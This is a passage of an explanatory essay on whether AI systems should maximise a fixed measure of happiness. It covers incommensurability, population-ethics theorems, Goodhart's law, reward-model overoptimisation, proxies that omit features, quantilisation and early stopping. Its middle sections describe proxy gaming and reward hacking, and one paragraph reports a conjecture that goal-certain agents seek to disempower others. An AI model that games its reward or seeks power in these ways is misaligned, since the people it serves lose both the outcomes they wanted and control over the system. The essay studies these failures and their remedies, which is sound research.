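The more serious objection is that Cara may not know which life is better. Someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher still won't be able to tell after a neighbour adds a stone to one of them, even though both hills have definite heights. The small-improvement argument can't rule this out, because ignorance would produce the same pattern of judgements. But anyone who makes this objection should be able to say what Cara doesn't know. For Bentham and Edgeworth, this was the total of pleasure minus pain in each life. If happiness includes more than pleasure, it is less clear what it would be. The philosophers Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl object on different grounds, holding that the logic of comparative words such as "better" leaves no room for incommensurability.

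Even if incommensurability exists, people still have to choose. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that a choice may be inescapable even when the chooser's judgement is incomplete. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Suppose Cara can choose the quiet life, the quiet life with a greenhouse, or the adventurous life. The plain quiet life is not maximal, because adding the greenhouse makes it better. If the other two options are incommensurable, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

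In his 2016 lecture, Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two attacks, one that would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone and one that would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as well as anyone could and still be unable to rank the two. But he can judge both less bad than the destruction of all of Iraq, so he has good reason to choose either of them over that. Sen doesn't think the difficulty comes from the lack of a common unit, since someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them.

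To maximise, in Sen's sense, is to choose an option that no other option beats. How far this narrows the choice depends on how many pairs of options can be ranked. If ten options fall into two groups of five, with a strict ranking within each group but none between them, the best option in each group remains. If no pair can be ranked, all ten options remain.

Maximal choices can also go wrong in sequence. Cara might give up the quiet life with a greenhouse for the adventurous life, and later give up the adventurous life for the quiet life without a greenhouse. Neither exchange is for something worse, but after both she has lost the greenhouse. The philosopher John Broome replies that when she chose adventure over the quiet life with a greenhouse, she also rejected everything worse than that life. He thinks she should stand by that rejection unless she now disowns the earlier decision. This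 prevents the loss, but it makes what Cara should choose depend on her past as well as her current options.

Caspar Hare's puzzle about risk is harder to deal with. Suppose Cara can pick one of two tickets before a coin toss, and both lives can be improved slightly.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Improved quiet life | Improved adventurous life |
| Second ticket | Adventurous life | Quiet life |

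The first ticket seems better, because it offers Cara the same chances of the same two lives, plus a bonus either way. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the first ticket's result is no better than the second's. Hare thinks she should take the first ticket. Sen's distinction doesn't settle this, because it is about how to choose from a ranking, not how to rank gambles.

### Sharper meanings of "happier"

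"Happier" may instead be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but for some in between there is no fact about whether they are bald, even if we count their hairs. One way to handle a vague word is to list the precise meanings it could reasonably have, called sharpenings, and assert only what is true on all of them. For a group of people, "happier" could mean having a higher average, median or minimum score. Under a third plan, R, all four people would score 7.

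| Meaning of "happier" | P (6, 6, 6, 6) | Q (9, 9, 9, 1) | R (7, 7, 7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Higher median | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Higher minimum | 6 | 1 | 7 |

R beats P in every row, so an official who acts only on rankings that hold under every meaning can choose R over P. This rule doesn't rank Q against either P or R, so it rules out only P.

R would beat P under any rule that favours a plan when it makes everyone better off, provided the scores measure the right thing. If one precise meaning of "happy" is pleasure, R must also bring each person more pleasure, which a higher life satisfaction score doesn't guarantee.

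Broome and others think vagueness also explains cases like Cara's. Suppose the quiet life scores 8 out of 10 for calm and 2 for excitement, and the adventurous life scores 2 and 8. Suppose also that a life's goodness is a weighted average of its two scores, and that the meaning of "good life" allows any weight on calm from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4 the quiet life scores 4.4 and the adventurous life 5.6, while at 0.6 the scores are reversed. If the greenhouse raises the quiet life's calm score to 8.1, the verdict changes only for weights between about 0.496 and 0.5, so this small improvement doesn't settle the comparison.

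The small-improvement pattern can therefore arise from vagueness, without a fourth relation or any deep incomparability. Broome also argues on technical grounds that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but critics have produced counterexamples to the principle behind his argument. Vagueness seems to be a good enough explanation for many cases. It implies that under each precise meaning of "better", one life is better or the two are equal, though language doesn't determine which meaning to use.

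Acting only on agreement has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which meanings are reasonable, and each one they add can reduce the number of verdicts that all the meanings support, but never increase it. Waiting for agreement is also a choice to keep whichever plan, P or Q, the city already follows. If that plan is Q, the fourth person stays at 1.

### Arrhenius's theorems and uncertain objectives

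Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, applied the idea of incomplete rankings to machines. His paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single fixed utility function. The argument relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes.

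Both the total and the mean can give results that are hard to accept when the number of people can change. On a scale where any life above zero is worth living, a million people at 90 have a total wellbeing of 90 million. A hundred million people at 1 have a total of 100 million, so the total ranks them higher even though their lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. The mean avoids it, but adding a million people at 80 to the original million would lower the mean to 85, while adding one tortured person at −100 would lower it only to about 89.9998, so by the mean it would be better to add the tortured person.

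Arrhenius proved that no other formula satisfies all the conditions most people would want. His simplest theorem can be illustrated with four populations:

- W is a million people at 90.
- X is the same million at 91, plus an enormous crowd at 1.
- Y has as many people as X, all at 2.
- Z has as many people as Y, all at 3.

X seems at least as good as W, because the original million are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Y seems at least as good as X if the crowd is large enough, because it replaces great inequality with equality and makes most people better off. Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off. But W seems at least as good as Z, since a very happy population should be at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Together, these judgements imply that Z is better than itself. Any complete ranking must therefore reject at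 least one of them.

Eckersley proposes letting the system be uncertain. One version uses a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Leaving only W and Z unranked wouldn't help, because the other three judgements still imply that Z is better than W, so at least two of the four comparisons must be left out. The other version assigns probabilities to many complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be ¼ or more. For a loop with n + 1 steps, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more. A system built this way could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeded the next action's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

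Defenders of a single objective can point out that the loop requires populations of different sizes, so it can't arise in a choice between P, Q and R, where the same four people exist whichever is chosen. Eckersley replies that systems for allocating medical care already make trade-offs between the length and quality of people's lives and their fertility. He also argues that learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the conflict between the conditions as long as the system outputs a complete ranking.

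Another answer is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Michael Huemer, for example, defends the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. A defender of a single scale could instead combine the competing measures, weighting each by how confident the system is in it. A system that is 70% confident in the total and 30% confident in the mean would maximise 0.7 times the total plus 0.3 times the mean. For population W, however, the total contributes 63 million and the mean contributes 27, so the mean has almost no influence. Eckersley objects that no exchange rate between a total and an average makes sense.

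He then conjectures that powerful agents certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He compares the first kind of agent to totalitarian movements but offers no proof. There is some reason to doubt the claim about uncertain agents, because an agent unsure which of several goals is right may still want money and power, which would help with all of them.

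### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of human preferences at all. They object both to how researchers infer those preferences and to what systems then do with them. A common method for inferring preferences assumes that a person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility to that person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

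This method goes wrong when applied to Cara. If she chooses each life half the time, the model infers that their utilities are equal, say 5 each. Suppose the greenhouse adds 0.01 to the utility of the quiet life. With β = 1, the model predicts that Cara will choose the quiet life 50.25% of the time, which is close to how she behaves. But a machine that maximises U for her will choose it every time, because the model treats her inability to rank the two lives as a tie, which the greenhouse breaks.

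Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learned utilities suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. In other settings, they would have systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as the norms of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms. Such an assistant might help Cara find out what each life involves without calculating which one she should have. The proposal is more a research agenda than a finished design, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim a decisive argument for any one part of it.

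Defenders of a single objective can appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and warn that an agent that violates its conditions may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, as Cara did when she lost her greenhouse. But one of those conditions is that the agent can rank every pair of options, which the critics deny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that an agent can avoid being exploited in this way without a complete ranking, and Broome's advice to Cara is one way to do so.

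The other reply is that norms only move the problem to the choice of norm. A hospital with one free bed and two patients could give it to whoever arrived first, without claiming to know which patient would gain more happiness. But the hospital would have to choose that rule over a lottery or a rule that favours the sickest patient. A defender of a single objective would ask what makes it the better rule, and would expect the answer to involve how well the patients' lives go. The critics can answer that fairness and trust matter too, and that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on how much each of these matters.

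## The case that any written measure fails when it is maximised

Suppose the doubts about a single scale are mistaken, and every outcome has a true utility, a number for how good it is by the standards of the people who set the goal. Nobody can write down a complete rule for calculating that number, so any maximising system has to maximise a proxy. Some AI safety researchers argue that this is enough to make maximising dangerous, even when the proxy is less crude than counting smiles. A proxy can match true utility closely in every situation anyone has checked and still give a terrible option the highest score once the system searches widely enough.

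### Four ways a proxy loses its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four mechanisms, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than measurement error. Suppose a city tries out many programmes for lonely people and keeps the one that raises life satisfaction scores the most. Let G be a programme's true effect, ξ the error in measuring it, and M = G + ξ the measured effect, all relative to the average programme. The winner comes top partly because it works and partly because its error was lucky. If G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance, luck accounts for half of its apparent advantage:

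1. G and ξ have the same distribution and neither depends on the other, so swapping them makes no difference to how M behaves.
2. Among programmes with a measured effect of m, the average of G must therefore equal the average of ξ.
3. The two averages add up to m, so each is m/2.

If the variances differ, the share of the advantage that is real is a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the true effect, G, and b is the variance of the error, ξ. If b is three times a, a quarter of the advantage is real.

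Selecting the best-scoring programme is still worthwhile despite this effect. Suppose the true effects and the errors each have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of half a point. On average, the best-scoring of ten programmes will score 1.09 points above a typical one but be only 0.54 points better. The best-scoring of a thousand will score 2.29 points above a typical one and be 1.15 points better. A perfect measure would have found a programme 1.62 points better among the thousand, so the city loses by using the proxy but still gains from the wider search.

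Extremal Goodhart occurs when maximising a proxy leads to options unlike those on which it was tested. Suppose that x social events a week change a person's life satisfaction by 0.5x − 0.05x² points. Researchers who study people with two events or fewer will see gains of 0.45 points for one and 0.8 for two, and a straight line of 0.4 points per event fits well. A system that maximises the line will schedule as many events as it can. At fourteen events a week the line predicts a gain of 5.6 points, but the true result is a loss of 2.8, because the squared term was too small to notice in the range the researchers studied. In other cases the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. Yudkowsky's permanently fixed smiles are an example, because smiling no longer depends on mood.

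In causal Goodhart, the attempt to raise the measure breaks its link with the goal, as in Steele's example of the wedding rings. Suppose a company uses cameras to count smiles because happy staff smile more. If managers order everyone to smile, the count rises but happiness doesn't. If someone edits the cameras' log, the count rises without any change in smiling or happiness. The link can also weaken when an intervention does make staff happier. Friendly supervisors make staff happier and also make them smile out of politeness. Giving every team a friendly supervisor may raise both happiness and smiling, but the remaining differences in smiling will then mostly reflect habit. The count will be a worse guide to who is happy, so raising it further may achieve little.

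In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with their own goals responds to the measure. If a city pays a charity for each point its clients gain in life satisfaction, the charity has a reason to recruit people in the worst week of their lives, many of whom would have recovered anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story in which the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

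Suppose a city recommends whichever apps score highest for user happiness, and that the score is the true benefit plus an error X. A developer who cares only about advertising revenue, A, can look for designs in which the product A × X is large. In these designs, revenue and error are either both high or both low. The city picks apps with high scores, which tend to have high errors, so it recommends the lucrative ones. Revenue may be unrelated to the score across all possible designs, but the developer can link the two, without any payment, by choosing which designs to submit.

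### How large errors decide what selection achieves

Regressional Goodhart looked mild because normally distributed errors are very rarely extreme. Errors with heavier tails, where huge values are much more common, give different results.

Suppose a plan's true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Its proxy score is that value plus an independent error, and the score has no upper limit. A system keeps only the plans that score above some threshold. The table gives the average true value of the plans it keeps, for three kinds of error.

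| Error | Threshold 11 | Threshold 20 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.96 |
| Exponential, mean 2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Power law, mean 2 (large errors become eight times rarer each time their size doubles) | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The power-law proxy looks as good as the normal one at a threshold of 11, but at 100 it is barely better than picking plans at random, which would give an average of 5.

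A good plan truly worth 9 needs an error of 91 to pass a threshold of 100, while a bad plan truly worth 1 needs an error of 99. With a normal error, 91 is more than 10⁸² times as likely as 99, so almost every plan that passes is a good one. With an exponential error, the good plan is about 55 times as likely to pass. This ratio is the same at every threshold above 10, so raising the threshold further does not change the proportion of good plans among those that pass. With a power law, an error of 91 is only about 1.3 times as likely as one of 99. A very high score is then evidence of an extremely large error, and we can learn almost nothing about the plan from it.

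*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts such outcomes into three types. In benign Goodhart, the score and the true value become almost uncorrelated among the top scorers, but selection still drives the true value to its maximum. In weak Goodhart, the average true value stays below a ceiling that is lower than the maximum, however high the threshold. In strong Goodhart, selection drives the true value to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses "strong" more loosely, for any case in which higher scores go with lower true values among the top scorers, as they do for a while in the power-law case.

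Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options returns to what it would have been without selection as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

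A high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection when the proxy is maximised. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for the heavy-tailed case, if the correlation is 0.99 across all options, it is unsafe to select more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule doesn't always hold. In one of their examples, where the true value also follows a power law, the damage appears only when selection is narrowed to about one option in four million.

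Everything so far assumes that the error is independent of the true value. When it isn't, the results can be much worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of strong Goodhart, the options with the lowest true value tend to have the largest errors, as might happen if people overrate the apps that do them least good. A very high score is then a sign of a bad option, and the average true value falls towards zero as the score rises. It falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, so light tails can be dangerous too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so checking only the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem.

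They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The test used to choose the algorithm gets the user's original taste right but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, predicted satisfaction has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099 in the simulation's units, has a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version has a true satisfaction of 56,539. This is a toy model with one user and one number for taste, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it suggestive and not compelling, but it shows that a fairly small mistake about people can be enough to make a measure fail when it is maximised.

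Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which are learned functions that predict human approval and serve as training targets for language models. Developers usually penalise a language model for straying too far from how it behaved before this training. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when the trained model rarely produces anything that was very improbable under the original. How well the penalty guards against errors in the reward model depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Suppose a model behaves as before except that, once in a million replies, it produces text that the reward model overrates by a billion points. Its average reward rises by 1,000, though its replies are no better. If errors follow a power law, with errors above x having probability 1/x³, the divergence is only about 0.00005, so the penalty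 is tiny. If errors are exponential with mean 1, the same change produces a divergence of about 1,000, so the penalty is far larger.

Kwa and colleagues then sampled tens of thousands of texts and examined the scores two open reward models gave them. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous, and a deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. This is fairly good news about those two models, both small by current standards. But the tails of the scores are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. The reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are.

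*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that to know the tail of the error, one would have to know the true goal well enough to subtract it from the proxy, and then nobody would need the proxy. It concludes that no one can find the point at which optimisation starts to do harm before reaching it, and that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first conclusion seems right, at least for goals as complicated as human happiness. The second is weaker, because not knowing how heavy a tail is doesn't show that it is heavy, although an error that can grow in many directions nobody has thought of gives some reason to expect a heavy tail.

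### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy with no random error may still fail because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world described by a list of features, such as happiness, beauty and freedom. Each feature has a lower bound, and providing any of them uses up part of a fixed supply of resources. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them and rises whenever one of those rises.

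They prove that if the system's search settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system has settled on such a state, but beauty, which the proxy doesn't mention, is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce beauty slightly. The proxy doesn't change, and some of the budget becomes free.
3. Spend what is free on a little more happiness, which the proxy does mention. The proxy goes up.
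4. The original state therefore didn't maximise the proxy, which contradicts the first step.

Even without a dislike of beauty, the system will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in happiness, because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers a case with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state splits the budget equally, with 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

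Now let a system maximise x alone, starting from (3, 3), where true utility is 6. One path it could take is this:

| State | Happiness x | Beauty y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Unused budget spent on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together. Then the exchanges get steadily worse, until the system gives up the last unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. But whether maximising the proxy does harm depends on how good things were to begin with. A city that starts from (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, ends at the same 4.25 and is better off.

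The theorem alone doesn't show that losing the missing features is bad. If the budget were x + y ≤ 5 and happiness counted double, so that true utility was 2x + y, spending everything on happiness would be right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true utility, the set of states that reach at least that level within the budget, ignoring the lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or take true utility below the chosen level. Given Compactness, maximising a proxy eventually takes true utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound on some missing feature is low enough.

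Neth finds this condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because, given the proviso about lower bounds, it implies only that some floor is low enough for disaster, not that the actual floor is that low. Neth's example satisfies Compactness, yet the city at (2, 2) gains because beauty stops falling at 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would end with happiness of about 4.32 and a true utility of about −5.68.

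Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true utility with a worst possible value. Every state within the budget is at least as good as that minimum, including states with less and less beauty without limit, so the set is unbounded. But a limit on how bad things can get shouldn't remove the problem. Neth squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, which doesn't change how states rank. Maximising happiness still leads to the same corner, even though Compactness no longer holds.

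He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound. When this holds, maximising the proxy can't reach any of these states, because it pushes every missing feature to its lower bound. Actual Balance requires that some missing feature is above its lower bound now, and that every feasible state in which this feature is at its bound is worse than the present state. When this holds, maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. Both conditions hold for the city at (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds at (2, 2).

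Actual Balance requires only that states can be ordered by true utility, and the order need not be complete, so someone who doubts that happiness and beauty share a cardinal scale can still accept it. They need only believe that a world stripped of beauty would be worse than the present one, however happy its people were. Most of the argument depends on that belief, and people may reasonably disagree about it. Many would accept the same claim about freedom, but fewer would accept it about beauty. A strict follower of Bentham would reject both claims, because he would value freedom and beauty only as sources of pleasure.

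The theorem covers where the search ends but not how long it takes to get there, which leaves room for remedies such as stopping early. It also assumes that a system can always cut one feature and use the resources this releases to increase another. If people could be happy only when they were free, cutting freedom wouldn't release any resources for increasing happiness, and the proof would fail at its third step. It is unclear whether happiness would still depend on freedom if the system modified people, as Hibbard came to think his own design would.

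### How much a safe proxy would have to say

If a system neglects beauty, people can add beauty to its proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that such patches can usually fix a particular failure, but think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They try to calculate how much information about people's real values a fixed proxy must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it.

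The calculation uses three numbers. The threshold, t, is the average true value below which they count the result as a catastrophe. The baseline, q, reflects how well things would go if the system maximised an objective unrelated to what people want, with a margin added for how much that result varies. They expect this to be close to zero, because a powerful system with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world without regard to anyone. Attainability, p, is the highest chance that any particular outcome has of being within the system's reach, averaged over the circumstances it might find itself in. Their theorem puts the information, in bits, at no less than

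(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))].

With t = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

A simple case shows why the answer takes this form. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, with 1% of them safe, and sort them into a million groups. Circumstances that the designer can't foresee will make only one group attainable, and the system will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy contains no information about people's values, that outcome will be safe 1% of the time. For it to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in about half of the groups, which takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group. Because each outcome's value is independent of the others, information about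 one group doesn't help with another, so the information needed adds up across all million groups.

Although 2.3 million bits would fit in a file of less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, collecting them from people would be slow. An answer to "Which of these two outcomes is better?" carries at most one bit, so someone who answered such a question every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than two years, even if no answer was redundant. The bound also grows quickly as p shrinks, reaching 2.3 trillion bits when p is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues have such magnitudes in mind. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs, and any exact history is very unlikely to be attainable.

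The argument's weak point is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, a system that learned how bad it is to torture one person would have learned nothing about how bad it is to torture another. Human values aren't independent in this way, and machine learning works only because similar cases tend to have similar answers.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption. They group outcomes into known cells, where all the outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells remain independent. A system can then generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The same formula applies, except that p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a given cell. If that chance is as high as one in a thousand for some cell, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300.

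They reply that the chance may not rise at all. Suppose actions have predictable results, and similar outcomes are attainable under the same circumstances, so that either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. Then a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. This is plausible for narrow cells, such as the many histories that differ only in the timing of one message, but not for broad ones. "Everyone is healthy, free and fairly content" covers an enormous variety of histories, and circumstances that rule out some of them will usually leave others attainable.

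The size of the bound therefore depends on how finely human values divide up the possibilities, which people also dispute when they argue over whether value is fragile. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Their result also applies to an objective that the designer fixes at the start and a system with no limits on its competence. They show that with suitable limits on competence, even a proxy that carries very little information can do some good.

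### Happiness as a proxy

In all these arguments, the goal is happiness, or something that includes it, and a system pursues a proxy instead. The psychologist Falk Lieder argues that felt happiness is itself a proxy, as grades are for learning. Students can use grades to judge how well they are learning, and ordinarily the best way to raise a grade is to learn more. But a student who cares only about grades will choose easy courses, memorise past papers and perhaps cheat. In the same way, feeling happy may be a sign that a person's friendships, work and health are going well. If a drug produced the feeling directly, the feeling would not be evidence of this.

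On this view, even a perfect measure of happiness could fail in the ways described above, because the four mechanisms would apply to feelings as they do to survey scores. A maximiser of happiness would leave some other features, including friendship and achievement, at their lowest possible levels.

Giving the feeling only a little weight of its own might not help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines an agent that can either stay at a useful intermediate stage or go on to the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward once, and the agent then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent can reach it about once every hundred steps, for an average of about 1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives the intermediate stage a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent gets 5 at every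 step it stays there. An agent that maximises its average reward will stay there permanently. Likewise, if a measure gives some credit to pleasant feelings, a person who finds a reliable way to feel pleasant all day might score higher than one who works for years on something worthwhile.

The example assumes that the means is continuously available, that the end is rare, and that the agent cares only about the long-run average. It also assumes that pleasant feelings are only a means, which Bentham, Edgeworth and Ng would deny. For them, friendship and achievement are worth having because of the pleasure they bring, so they would say that the comparison with grades reverses means and end. The comparison is convincing to someone who thinks that a person kept permanently happy by a drug, with no friends and nothing to do, has missed most of what happiness was supposed to indicate, but Ng would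 question whether that person is missing anything.

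## The case that an imperfect goal can be pursued safely

The theorems about failing proxies describe a system that searches without limit for the highest score on a fixed measure. Some researchers accept the theorems and reply that nobody has to build such a system. They would limit the search so that the system benefits from the proxy early on and stops before the proxy fails. Others think the system should learn or interpret what people mean by happiness, and that giving it a fixed measure is a mistake.

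### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limited kind of search called quantilisation. Her abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces, describes a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would pick the plan with the highest score. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a city's planners might propose. It ranks these plans by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random.

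Suppose each plan does some amount of harm that the proxy overlooks, and that this amount is never below zero. The expected harm is then at most 1/q times its ordinary level:

1. Let γ(a) be the probability that the planners would propose plan a.
2. If a is in the best fraction q, the quantiliser picks it with probability γ(a)/q. Otherwise it never picks a. Either way, the probability is at most γ(a)/q.
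3. Expected harm is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times its harm. Every term is at most 1/q times what it was for the planners, so the total is too.

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous plan, even if every disastrous plan has a top score, while a maximiser might pick one every time.

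The table shows what the city gives up for this protection if the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating the planners) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | no protection |

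Going from the best 1% to the best 0.01% raises the score by about half and the possible risk a hundredfold.

Taylor also proved that no other method does better on these terms, as *when to use quantilization* explains. If designers know nothing about where the harm lies, it could all lie in a single plan. To keep expected harm within 100 times the ordinary level, they must make no plan more than 100 times its ordinary probability. They get the highest score under that limit by raising plans to it one after another, starting with the best, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is quantilisation. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* concludes that the method makes sense when safe behaviour is easy to specify and it is hard to say anything about the harm.

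A popular way to get better answers from a language model works similarly. It draws N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Any particular answer is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single draw, so the best of 100 carries the same guarantee as q = 0.01. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if the true quality of the very top-scoring answers falls back to the average, and some number of draws beats the average, then some finite number of draws is best. The power-law errors described earlier cause this fall in quality. The proof doesn't give the best number, and finding it requires knowing how good the top-scoring answers really are.

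The weak point of quantilisation is the ordinary distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A city's planners may be a fair source for plans like those they have made before, but a task nobody has attempted has no record of ordinary behaviour. The system also cannot find a plan that the planners would never propose. The guarantee weakens over a series of choices. If the system picks separately from the best 1% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the ordinary distribution. And if the overlooked effects can be good or bad and average zero, multiplying that average by 100 does not limit the harm, because the choice may keep the bad effects and lose the good ones.

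Nobody has a standard way to build such a system either. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

### Stopping early

A system that improves gradually could stop before further gains on the proxy make it do worse on the true goal. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) work out when to stop if the designers can't state the true goal but can put an upper limit on how far the proxy is from it. They measure this distance as an angle, θ.

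Suppose a city's proxy counts only happiness, and its officials are sure that a unit of beauty is worth no more than 0.58 units of happiness. On a graph with happiness on the horizontal axis and beauty on the vertical one, the direction of true improvement is then within an angle θ = 30° of horizontal. While there are spare resources, the system moves straight along the happiness axis. Once they run out, it has to give up beauty to get more happiness, and gains less happiness per unit of distance on the graph. The rule is to stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its initial value, which here means half.

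If a step gains one unit of happiness and loses one unit of beauty, its length is √2 and the gain per unit of distance is 0.71, so the system continues. This is right because the lost beauty is worth at most 0.58 units of happiness. If the step loses two units of beauty instead, its length is √5 and the gain per unit of distance is 0.45. The system stops, since the lost beauty could be worth as much as 1.15 units of happiness. In the full model, the axes show how often the system takes each action in each situation, and the true goal is a weighted sum of these frequencies.

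Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds with randomly generated goals. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops as soon as going further might reduce the reward for any goal within the angle, even if it would increase the reward for most of the others. If the designers set θ too low, the system may do as much damage as one with no stopping rule.

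### Staying close to familiar behaviour

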